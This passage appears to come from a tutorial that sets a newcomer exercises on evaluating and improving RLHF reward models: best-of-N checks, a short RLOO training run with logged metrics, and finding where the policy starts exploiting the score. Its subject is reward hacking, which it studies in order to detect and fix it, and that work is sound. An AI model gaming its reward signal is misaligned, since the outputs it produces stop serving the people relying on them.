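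The newcomer should run **best-of-N sampling**, in which a fixed policy writes 16 summaries for each of several hundred posts and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. An independent judge then compares that summary with a random one and with the longest. The reward model's choice should clearly beat both. Ivison and colleagues had every reward model choose from the same responses, so that any difference came from the scores alone. The newcomer should also sample many more summaries for a few posts, read the top-scoring ones, and write down three ways a policy might exploit the score.

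**The newcomer should train a policy briefly.** Ziegler first tested each algorithm on a very easy problem, and the same approach works here. The first reward can be a program that gives a point for any summary under 20 words. If the policy doesn't quickly learn to write summaries that short, the training code has a bug. The newcomer can then switch to the reward model and use RLOO, which needs no value function, with four responses per post. At every checkpoint, the newcomer should record the reward, the KL divergence, the average length, the share of summaries that end properly, and the independent judge's win rate.

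The newcomer should be able to identify the checkpoint where the win rate peaked, show what the policy exploited after that, and say whether that exploit was one of the three predictions. The final win rate need not be high, since two of the four published 1-billion-parameter runs failed badly. The last exercise is to add preference pairs that penalize the exploit, retrain the reward model and repeat the run. If the exploit disappears and the win rate peaks higher, the newcomer has made the reward model better for policy optimization.
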